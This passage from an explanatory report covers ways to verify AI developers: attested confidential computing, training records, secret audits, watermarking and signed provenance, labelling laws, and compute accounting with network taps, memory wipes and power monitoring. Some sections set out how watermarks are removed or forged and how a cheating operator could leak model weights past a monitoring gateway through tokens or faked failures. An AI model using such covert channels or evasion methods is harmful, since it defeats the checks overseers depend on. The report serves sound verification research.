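| B300 | Running various models | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

Both Blackwell studies come from companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's headline figures are single measurements. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and didn't test whether the protection holds.

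*AViD Workshop 2026* describes current systems as typically unsuitable for leading models whose weights fill several terabytes. On the B200 and B300, Nvidia supports confidential mode for groups of up to eight GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of usable memory in total and eight B300s about 2.3 TB, and the service needs some of that for things other than weights. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that a whole rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips can run in confidential mode at near-normal speed, which would raise the limit, but a leading training run uses many racks.

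When GPUs are joined, a customer also can't verify every part of the connection between them. On the B300, the machine's owner runs the software that manages the switches between GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that attestation covers neither that software nor the routing it sets up.

### Two company designs

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design the company developed with Pattern Labs. The design puts a small loader in its own virtual machine, because most of the software on a server that runs Claude can change often and attesting all of it would require a new expected value after every update. Only the loader handles unencrypted prompts and weights on that server, and it accepts only programs signed by a build system that requires several engineers to review the code. A fault elsewhere on the server therefore shouldn't expose the data.

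Anthropic still planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. This was because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with them weren't well established. Anthropic described the work as early research. The design mainly protects Anthropic and its users against intruders. It would offer more to a regulator if outsiders checked the code and ran their own keyservers, an option Anthropic said it was exploring.

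Google's Private AI Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a user's phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims that the user's data is inaccessible to anyone else, "including Google". AMD processors run the front-end servers in protected environments, and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) run the Gemini models on a hardened platform. A server receives its credentials only if its measurements match Google's internal reference values.

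Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), they conclude that the system protects strongly against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose the data. The phone relies on a built-in key and on Google's own systems to check the servers' reports. One of those systems, Borg Prime, could authorise a modified server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. The reviewers considered some power of this kind unavoidable, since whoever designs the chip that processes the data could build in a way to extract it. Their review did not cover the AMD platform.

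Google publishes hashes of the programs its servers run, but in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until they can, an outsider can't confirm that the servers run the published programs.

### Attested training records

Attestation can also connect a model to its training data. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a demonstration by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security. A TPM measures the software on the training machine at startup, then ties hashes of the training code and data to a hash of the finished weights in one signed record. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the training, so rounding differences don't matter.

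A record from trusted hardware could help show that a developer used no data beyond the committed files, which is the claim that replay handles worst. If the verifier has read the training program and knows that it takes data only from those files, a valid record is evidence that nothing else went into that run, not even a single book. As with replay, somebody still has to inspect the files, and any model that the run started from needs a record too.

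AICert worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nobody outside the project had audited it. Unlike a trusted execution environment, a TPM also doesn't isolate the training program from the machine's owner.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, provides that isolation with Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. The system makes a signed record of every step from preparing the data to deploying the model, and each record contains hashes of the records behind its inputs. A verifier can therefore trace a model back as far as the records go. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, but the tests only involved fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and some search-ranking models with about 2 billion parameters. Atlas couldn't yet attest what happened on a GPU.

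The start-up EQTY Lab has worked with Intel and Nvidia on something similar. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison demonstrated signed records for a medical imaging model and put the overhead at 10% of the computing. The 10% is the company's own figure, from a short talk.

### Secret tests on a secret model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of the arrangement mentioned earlier, in which an evaluator runs secret questions on a developer's secret model:

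1. A protected environment starts up, creates a key pair and produces a report that contains the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts its model with the new key, and the auditor does the same with its test program and questions.
3. The environment decrypts both, runs the tests in a sandbox and releases a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model and the tests, and the environment publishes it in a log.

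Later, a customer can send a question to another protected environment, which loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The environment returns the answer with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and its score. This addresses the earlier worry that a company might have one model evaluated and serve another.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro system, which had no GPU support. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The same work cost $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection, so much of the difference came from the missing GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost about five times as much as normal.

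Rounding the weights to 4 bits saved memory, but the rounded model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version on the GPU. The system can prove that the rounded model came from the original, but a safety score for one may not hold for the other. OpenMined is also working on confidential audits, and Koen van der Veen presented its approach at the AViD workshop.

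### Who could fake a report

All these systems depend on the chip maker's signature. Someone who stole the maker's signing keys, or extracted the key from one genuine chip, could sign a report for a machine running different software. The verifier would still see a valid signature and the expected value. If two rival states relied on such a system and the maker were subject to the laws of one of them, that state might be able to compel the maker to help it forge reports.

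Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes it harder to pass off a false score, but it also makes the model and the audit questions easier to steal, because an attacker needs to compromise only one of the systems.

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current trusted hardware products. Intel and AMD don't design these products to prevent such attacks, and Atlas excludes physical attacks too. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, so their security argument now looks too optimistic. A cloud customer may accept this limitation if the data centre is well guarded, but a regulator can't if the guards work for the company it is inspecting.

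Software flaws also matter. Ansari describes the history of SGX, Intel's earlier system, as a warning, because researchers repeatedly found ways around its protection. A maker can often fix such flaws with an update, and a verifier can reject machines that lack the update because the report includes the firmware's measurement. However, some of the cryptography is built into the chip, so if it becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

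### Making tampering visible

One reply is to put the machine in an enclosure that records any attempt to open it. Ansari argues that verifiers should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because no hardware is likely to withstand a state that has unlimited time with it. Anyone who tampered with the machine would then risk discovery at the next inspection. At the AViD workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware itself. However, according to the workshop report, attestation alone is insufficient against a state that controls the data centre and should be combined with measurements from outside.

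Open hardware would reduce the need to trust the chip's maker. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its software, so rival parties can examine them for flaws or hidden functions. Those parties would also need to check that the factory built the published design.

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), by Petrie and colleagues. It puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, and seals it in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Ansari, this processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out. It could produce records of how much computation the chip had done and which data it had used, and show that certain operations had not taken place. If somebody broke the seal, the processor would erase its keys and could disable the chip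 permanently. The proposal recommends an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor.

Ansari considers FlexHEG technically plausible but notes that it has no working prototype. Nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip. One successful attack on the guarantee processor would defeat all its functions at once. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. In the meantime, a developer could use older chips without a guarantee processor for work it didn't want to declare.

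## Can a text or image found in the world be traced to the system that made it?

An outsider can often trace a text or image to an AI company if the company marked it, signed it or kept a copy, and if later edits haven't destroyed the evidence. This usually identifies the company rather than the model. If the outsider finds no such evidence, an AI system may still have made the text or image.

With provable inference, the provider sends evidence along with the answer. But a teacher checking an essay or an editor checking a photograph has only the item itself, which somebody may have shortened, translated or retouched. Because they don't know the prompt, the random seed or the time of the request, they can't replay the computation, even if they have the weights.

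Some programs try to recognise AI text by its style alone. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes these programs as inconsistent, with more false positives for some groups, such as non-native speakers. They may also get worse as models write more like people. The alternatives all require the model's provider to prepare in advance.

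### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to hide a signal in a model's choice of words without retraining the model. For each token, the program does the following:

1. It hashes the previous token together with a secret key.
2. It uses the hash to seed a random generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, for example half and half.
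3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

The lists change at every step, so a word that is green in one place may be red in another. If δ is 2, the program multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. When two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But a red word with a 99% probability keeps at least 93%, so the model usually still writes "Obama" after "Barack".

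To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, which doesn't require the model. A writer who doesn't know the key will pick green tokens about half the time. If G of the T tokens are green, the test calculates

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations above the expected count. In a text of 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. If 130 tokens are green,

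z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which gives about three false positives per 100,000 texts. The test detected 98.4% of the watermarked 200-token passages they generated with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. These passages averaged 159.5 green tokens.

The passages the test missed were mostly predictable ones, such as text the model had memorised. If there is only one sensible way to continue a famous sentence or a standard line of code, the program cannot favour green words. Repetition can make the test flag human writing by mistake. If a person keeps using a name whose second word is green, each use raises the count, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

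*STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses the same scheme to mark datasets, so that their owners can run the kind of training test described earlier.

### Tournament sampling

Raising the scores of green words changes the model's overall word choice, which can harm quality. SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind system that Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature*, avoids this by choosing each token through a small tournament.

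In a three-round version, the program draws eight candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A hash of the secret key and the last four tokens gives every token in the vocabulary three random scores, each 0 or 1. The program pairs up the candidates, and in each pair the one with the higher first score wins, with ties broken at random. The four winners compete on the second score and the last two on the third. The final winner becomes the next token in the text. The experiments generally used 30 rounds.

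Suppose that "big" and "large" are equally likely and there is only one round. Half the time, both candidates are the same word, which has a 50% chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time, the candidates differ, and there is a 75% chance that at least one scores 1. The winner's average score is therefore 0.625, compared with 0.5 for ordinary text. A detector averages the scores over the whole text and checks whether the result is higher than chance would explain. Because the scores are random, each word still appears half the time on average. If the model gives one word a probability of 100%, all the candidates are the same and the tournament leaves no signal.

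Google tested a watermark on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were positive differed by 0.01% and the share that were negative by 0.02%, both within the range of chance. This is good evidence that users don't mind the watermark, but the experiment didn't measure how often the detector works on text that people have copied and edited. In a test on a smaller model, the watermark increased the time to generate each token by only 0.57%.

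### How watermarks have spread

Google also uses the SynthID name for watermarks in images, video and audio, which work differently. TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?* (2026) explains that one neural network makes tiny changes to an image's pixels and a second looks for the resulting pattern. In Google's own tests, the mark held up reasonably well against compression, resizing, moderate changes in brightness and light cropping.

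Google had watermarked over 10 billion items with SynthID by May 2025. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* puts the total since 2023 at more than 180 billion for images and videos alone. In October 2026, Google opened its detector for images, video and audio to everyone. The detector also recognises marked content from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports a limit of about ten checks a day, meant to stop people from using the detector to learn how to remove the watermark. A statistical test can make false positives rare but not impossible, so Engadget goes too far in suggesting that looking for a watermark should eliminate them.

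Meta has its own watermark and detector, and Engadget cites a Reuters report that the detector sometimes missed Meta's own images. A journalist checking a picture may therefore need several detectors, and some companies that mark their images don't offer a public one.

Text watermarks became common later. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would mark text from its new models worldwide. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It planned to introduce the watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU over the following weeks. Developers outside the EU can switch it on for some models.

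Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* reports OpenAI's tests of an invisible watermark for ChatGPT text. With a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects like psychology. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of wording. In another test with 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words cut the detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

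Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of this length, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. At these rates, the detector would catch about 92 of the 100 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900. If the students who used ChatGPT had changed a quarter of the words, the detector would catch 17 of their essays and still wrongly flag nine others, so about a third of its accusations would be wrong. OpenAI says it has not opened the text detector to the public because of the risk of such errors, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers*. At launch, only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use it.

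### Can a watermark survive every edit?

Researchers call a watermark strong if nobody can remove it without making the text or image noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible.

The argument is that if a watermark detector has a low false positive rate, meaning it rarely flags unmarked text, only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt can carry the watermark. Someone who starts from a marked answer and moves at random among the good ones will therefore probably end up at an unmarked one. The new answer doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. For example, a student who wants to hide an essay's origin only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

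The proof assumes that the person removing the mark can judge whether a changed version is still as good, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. Repeating these changes must also be able to lead to any other good answer in a reasonable number of steps. The person doesn't need the secret key or a model as strong as the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues removed all three text watermarks and both image watermarks they tested, with only a minor loss of quality. For the green-word scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6.

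*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these assumptions hold in practice. Even after hundreds of changes, language models could still identify which of two original texts every altered text came from. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% against human judgements on a standard accuracy measure. Attempts to remove the watermark worked 26% of the time, or about 10% once people had rejected results that were worse than the original.

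This is good evidence that removing a text watermark was harder in 2025 than the proof suggests, but it doesn't refute the proof. Zhang and colleagues predicted that removal would get easier as models improved, and both experiments used models that are now well behind the best. A watermark that one determined person in ten can remove may still be useful for finding careless copying, though not for proving that a person wrote a text.

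Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove a limit that depends on neither assumption. They consider watermarks that hide a string of bits in the content. If an edit flips each bit with a probability of one half, the result is a random string, like the one a detector would read from unmarked content. A detector that still recognised the mark would also flag unmarked content. No watermark of this type can therefore survive changes to more than half of its bits, although simple designs can survive changes to just under half.

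The visible damage needed to reach that limit depends on the medium. Francati and colleagues found that one routine edit flipped about half the hidden bits of a recent image watermark, erasing it without visibly changing the picture. They tested only one image scheme, which wasn't Google's SynthID, so the result doesn't show how well SynthID would survive. Removing a text watermark, by contrast, typically requires extensive edits that alter the content.

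*CLUE-MARK* (2024) points to a further conflict between making a mark undetectable without the key and making it survive every change that preserves image quality. If nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, marking an image can't change its visible quality. Turning a marked image into an unmarked one would then preserve quality too, so the mark would have to survive even that change.

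### Forged marks

People can also forge watermarks. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of text watermarks, including their own. A forger could make a person's own essay look like AI text, or make a harmful text look like a particular company's work. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence when the accuser could have altered the item. Even a genuine mark may mean only that someone used a chatbot to correct their own writing.

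A detector open to everyone would be more useful to journalists, but it would also let anyone trying to forge or remove a watermark test each attempt. In one proposed solution, the provider computes a short summary of an image that stays the same after light edits, digitally signs the summary and hides the signature in the image, where anyone can check it. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that this would work if the right components existed. However, someone who could make a different image with the same summary could reuse the signature. The summary has to stay the same after harmless edits but change whenever the content does, which is hard to achieve.

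### Signed metadata

A company can instead attach a signed record to the file. The most widely used format is C2PA, developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Balan and colleagues explain that each file carries a manifest, which records who made the file, how and when, and which other files went into it. If those files have manifests too, a verifier can trace the history back through them.

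The tool that made or edited the file, such as a camera, an editing program or an AI service, signs a manifest. Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E, for instance, automatically add manifests that identify their images as synthetic. Each manifest includes a hash of the content, so a verifier can detect any later change.

An exact copy of the file keeps its manifest, but a screenshot doesn't, and many websites remove metadata from uploaded pictures. Cropping or resizing an image also breaks the link to the original signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the verifier has to trust that software, and anyone who compromised it could sign a false history for any image. A camera's signature can show that the camera took the picture, but not that the scene was real.

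A missing manifest doesn't show where an image came from, because most older cameras and many AI tools don't create manifests, and anyone can delete one. C2PA's "soft bindings" can recover some lost manifests by using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image to find them in a database. Balan and colleagues describe a registry of this kind, DECORAIT, which can recover the record even after visual edits. But this works only if the original maker registered the image and its fingerprint isn't mistaken for that of a similar image.

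### Keeping a copy of every answer

The provider can also save everything its models produce and search those records when someone submits a text. This doesn't change the models' output, and it works for text too predictable to watermark. Each record can include the exact model, the account and the time.

A service that writes a billion answers a day, at 2 KB each, can afford to store them all, since they add up to about 2 TB a day, or 730 TB a year. If it stored only hashes, changing a single comma in an answer would prevent a match. To find edited copies, it has to keep the text or a detailed fingerprint of it and search for similar entries. Short, common answers will match by chance.

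The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the provider has to keep and search its users' conversations. Courts can also order the provider to hand over stored conversations, as happened with 20 million ChatGPT logs. Dathathri and colleagues add that companies would have to coordinate, because a text could have come from any of them and each would have to search its own records.

An outsider also has to trust the provider's search. If the provider published a daily commitment to its log, it could later prove that an answer was in the log on a certain day. But it could still leave answers out, so a failed search would not prove that its model didn't write the text.

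### A model or only a company?

| | Watermark | Signed metadata | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check | Whoever has the key or access to a detector | Anyone who has the file and trusts the signer | The provider, or an auditor it admits |
| Work per check | Small, without running the model | One hash and one signature check per manifest | A search of all stored answers |
| What it identifies | Usually the company | The signer, and the model if the manifest names it | The model, account and time, if recorded |
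| What it survives | Some edits | Exact copying | Copying, and some edits if the search allows for them |

A provider could give each model its own watermark key, so that a match would identify the model. But the verifier would have to try every key, and each try adds another chance of a false positive. If each of 20 keys falsely matched three texts per 100,000, about 60 texts per 100,000 would be falsely matched overall. A match would also identify the model's name rather than its weights, because the provider could use the same key with different weights.

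None of these methods covers someone who runs an open model on their own computer, since they can leave out the watermark, the manifest and the log.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page sets out two duties. Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Professional users of AI systems must label deepfakes, as well as AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility.

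The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no duties beyond those in the Act. Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The marking duty concerns whether content is artificial, so a mark that doesn't identify the model could satisfy it.

California's AI Transparency Act requires more detail but doesn't cover text. The state passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio. Where feasible, the disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The amendment also requires large online platforms,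 from 1 January 2027, to show users any provenance data the platforms find in files.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text. Providers must add labels that people can see or hear, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata containing the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and inform their users. A user may ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

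## Can a third party check how much computing power was used, and for what?

A third party can estimate how much computing power a known data centre could have supplied, but nobody has yet tested a complete system for showing that none of it went to undeclared work. Outsiders can probably find most undeclared data centres with 10,000 or more leading chips, unless the owners hide them. Smaller ones are harder to find because they look much like ordinary buildings.

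### Counting the computation

There are two ways to work out how much computation a training run took. One starts from the model and uses the earlier rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of data. Running the model accounts for two of the six, and calculating the corrections to its weights for the other four. Therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

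6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters it uses for each token count.

The other way starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the owner secretly uses 5% of them for something else. At 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips do

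5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in 90 days. That is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model about two and a half times. To rule out even one such run in 90 days, a verifier would have to account for 98% of the computation in the building.

In what researchers call compute accounting, the verifier adds up the declared jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done. The method is weakest on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. If they reach 42% and the owner reports 40%, the difference over 90 days is again about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though no chip appears to be missing. Some training programs also repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips do more work than the first formula predicts.

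### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect forbidden training runs without measuring every operation. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) Shavit assumes the prover will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. The scheme has three parts.

The first is on the chip, where built-in software pauses the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The prover keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it for inspectors. The moments have to be random because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

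The second part is the training transcript. For every hash of weights that an inspector finds, the prover must produce a transcript that leads to those weights, and the verifier checks the transcript by replaying parts of the run. A fragment of weights reveals little by itself, but a false transcript would be very unlikely to lead to it because it is so specific to one training run.

The third part is a register that tracks every chip from the factory to its owner. Inspectors pick chips from it at random, compare serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this in the data centre, or the owner can send the chips to a neutral site.

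The number of inspections depends on what share of the prover's chips, q, took part in the forbidden run. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of having stored at least one in a given month. For a run that lasts a year, the number of chips to inspect that year for a 90% chance of catching it is

n = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.95 × q).

A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would keep 314 H100s busy for a year at full speed. If the company owns 100,000 H100s, the share used for the run (q) is 0.3%, and inspectors need to check 771 chips a year, compared with seven a year if it owns 1,000.

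Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232,000 would have to be checked each year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. There are now about 20 million leading AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

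The 90% in this calculation applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit. A run shared among several companies, each contributing a few chips, would also be hard to detect by auditing one of them.

A larger problem is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover submitted for monitoring. Many chips already in use also lack the security features that the scheme needs. Shavit presents the scheme as an outline with several unsolved problems.

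### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could serve four subgoals. The subgoals are the four checks introduced at the beginning, two for declared computations and two for undeclared ones.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own records of its work | The verifier has to trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace older chips |
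| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use, compared with declared work | Nobody can yet predict accurately enough what the work should draw |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie without being caught |
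| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages, hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" because each, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. The claim is most convincing for layers of different kinds. A backdoor in the AI chips would make the chips' records unreliable, but it wouldn't affect a meter on the power line or stop an engineer from reporting a violation.

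Similar layers of verification share weaknesses, and several layers that fail for the same reason give little more assurance than one. Network taps and physical sensors both depend on a small cluster of computers, secured by both sides, to replay samples of the declared work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation stay loyal.

The layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of those solutions are still only proposals.

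### Network taps

A company that secretly trains a model or runs one for a forbidden purpose usually wants to get the result out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It works as follows:

1. Traffic passes through the gateway after the data centre has removed the outer layer of encryption.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header where a cheat could hide a message. It uses random numbers that the prover and the verifier create together, each committing to a value before seeing the other's.
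3. It holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
4. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
5. A glass splitter on the verifier's cable gives the prover a copy of everything that goes out, so the prover can check that it contains only hashes.
6. The prover stores the original traffic. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data and show, by replay in a secure facility, that declared work explains it.

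Neither side needs to trust a processor made by the other, but both have to trust the splitter. The splitter is fused glass fibre with no electronics, so it is simple to inspect under a microscope, according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

The design depends on two conditions that the gateway can't enforce. The gateway must be the only way for data to leave the building, so somebody has to guard against hidden radios and signals sent along power lines. The prover must also keep all the hashed traffic for as long as the agreement lasts. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to do the replay, judge which work is allowed and search for hidden data centres. Their design doesn't limit secret messages coming in.

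The gateway also doesn't stop secret computation inside the building. It is meant to stop the results from leaving, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could still get past it. The biggest gap is in the model's answers. If replay tolerates rounding differences, a cheat can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens per second could then leak

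200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to carry out a model of 1 TB in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cheat controls every answer. Exact replay, which Cankaya demonstrated for a small model, could close most of this gap.

Faked hardware failures could also leak data, but much less of it. A cluster of this size would have about 96 genuine failures a day, and a cheat could encode about 13 bits in each faked one by choosing when the answer breaks off. At that rate, leaking the 1 TB model would take more than 17 million years, but a short message, such as the answer to one important question, could get out within a day.

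Nobody has built the gateway. Its designers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other teams have built equipment that does parts of the job at full speed. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for instance, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network.

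Taps at the edge of a data centre also suit a chatbot service better than training, because a chatbot's questions and answers cross the boundary, while a training run exchanges most of its data between chips inside. *A system overview* suggests drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster, or tapping the internal cables. The internal cables carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record only random samples. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether splitters work reliably at the speeds of such cables.

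### Leaving no room in memory

A chip can't work on a large model without holding it in memory. A verifier can therefore fill the memory with random data, which the prover can't compress or recreate from a formula, and ask for the contents of randomly chosen positions. If the prover has replaced 5% of the data, 90 such requests have a 99% chance of including at least one replaced position.

The prover could keep the random data on another machine and fetch it when asked, so the verifier times the replies. According to *A system overview*, a server reads its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds and reading from the fastest disks takes several microseconds. These differences are measurable in principle, but the paper's author, Cankaya, knows of no experiment that has distinguished one server's memory from another's over a network.

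At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal to base verification on such challenges or on cryptographic proofs that a machine has erased its memory. One advantage is that owners might not have to modify or replace their hardware.

The newest measurements come from Amodo Design. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports first experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips and estimates how long a wipe would take on the newer GB200. Wiping everything would take about 24 hours because disks are slow to write. Wiping a compute tray, the unit that holds several chips, would take about 43 minutes if the disks were left out. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the tray's working time, and a full wipe every week would take up 14%.

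Leaving the disks out of the wipe saves time, but a cheating prover could hide data on them unless somebody disconnects them first. The verifier also has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or the prover could move the data from one to another.

Wipes and taps work best together. A secret training run has to carry its weights and optimizer state from one step to the next, and a wipe destroys them unless the prover copies them out first. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they make up the 840 GB checkpoint from the earlier example. Even at the worst-case leak rate of 40 million bits per second, copying it out would take almost two days, so daily wipes would interrupt the run. But copying only the weights, in a 16-bit format, would take less than eight hours, so a prover willing to restart without the optimizer state could still make progress.

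A memory challenge shows what a machine holds in memory at one moment, not what it has computed since the previous challenge. Filling a chip's spare memory while it continues its declared work would cover more of that time, but nobody has yet developed a general protocol for this.

### Power and workload signals

A data centre's owner and its electricity supplier already measure how much power it uses. An H100 chip and its supporting equipment draw roughly 1 kilowatt, so secretly using 5,000 of these chips would add about 5 megawatts. That increase is easy to see at a site that should be idle, but at a site drawing 100 megawatts for declared work, it could be mistaken for the effect of a less efficient program or extra cooling in warm weather.

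Older models needed very little power by this standard. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of a 100-megawatt site. He also notes that power use alone can't show whether a site is training a model or running climate simulations or financial models, and that no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training this way.

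More detailed measurements may help. At the AViD workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early research on using the power signatures of AI chips to recognise what type of work they are doing. The measurements are too coarse to reveal much about a model, which makes them easier for a company or a rival state to accept.

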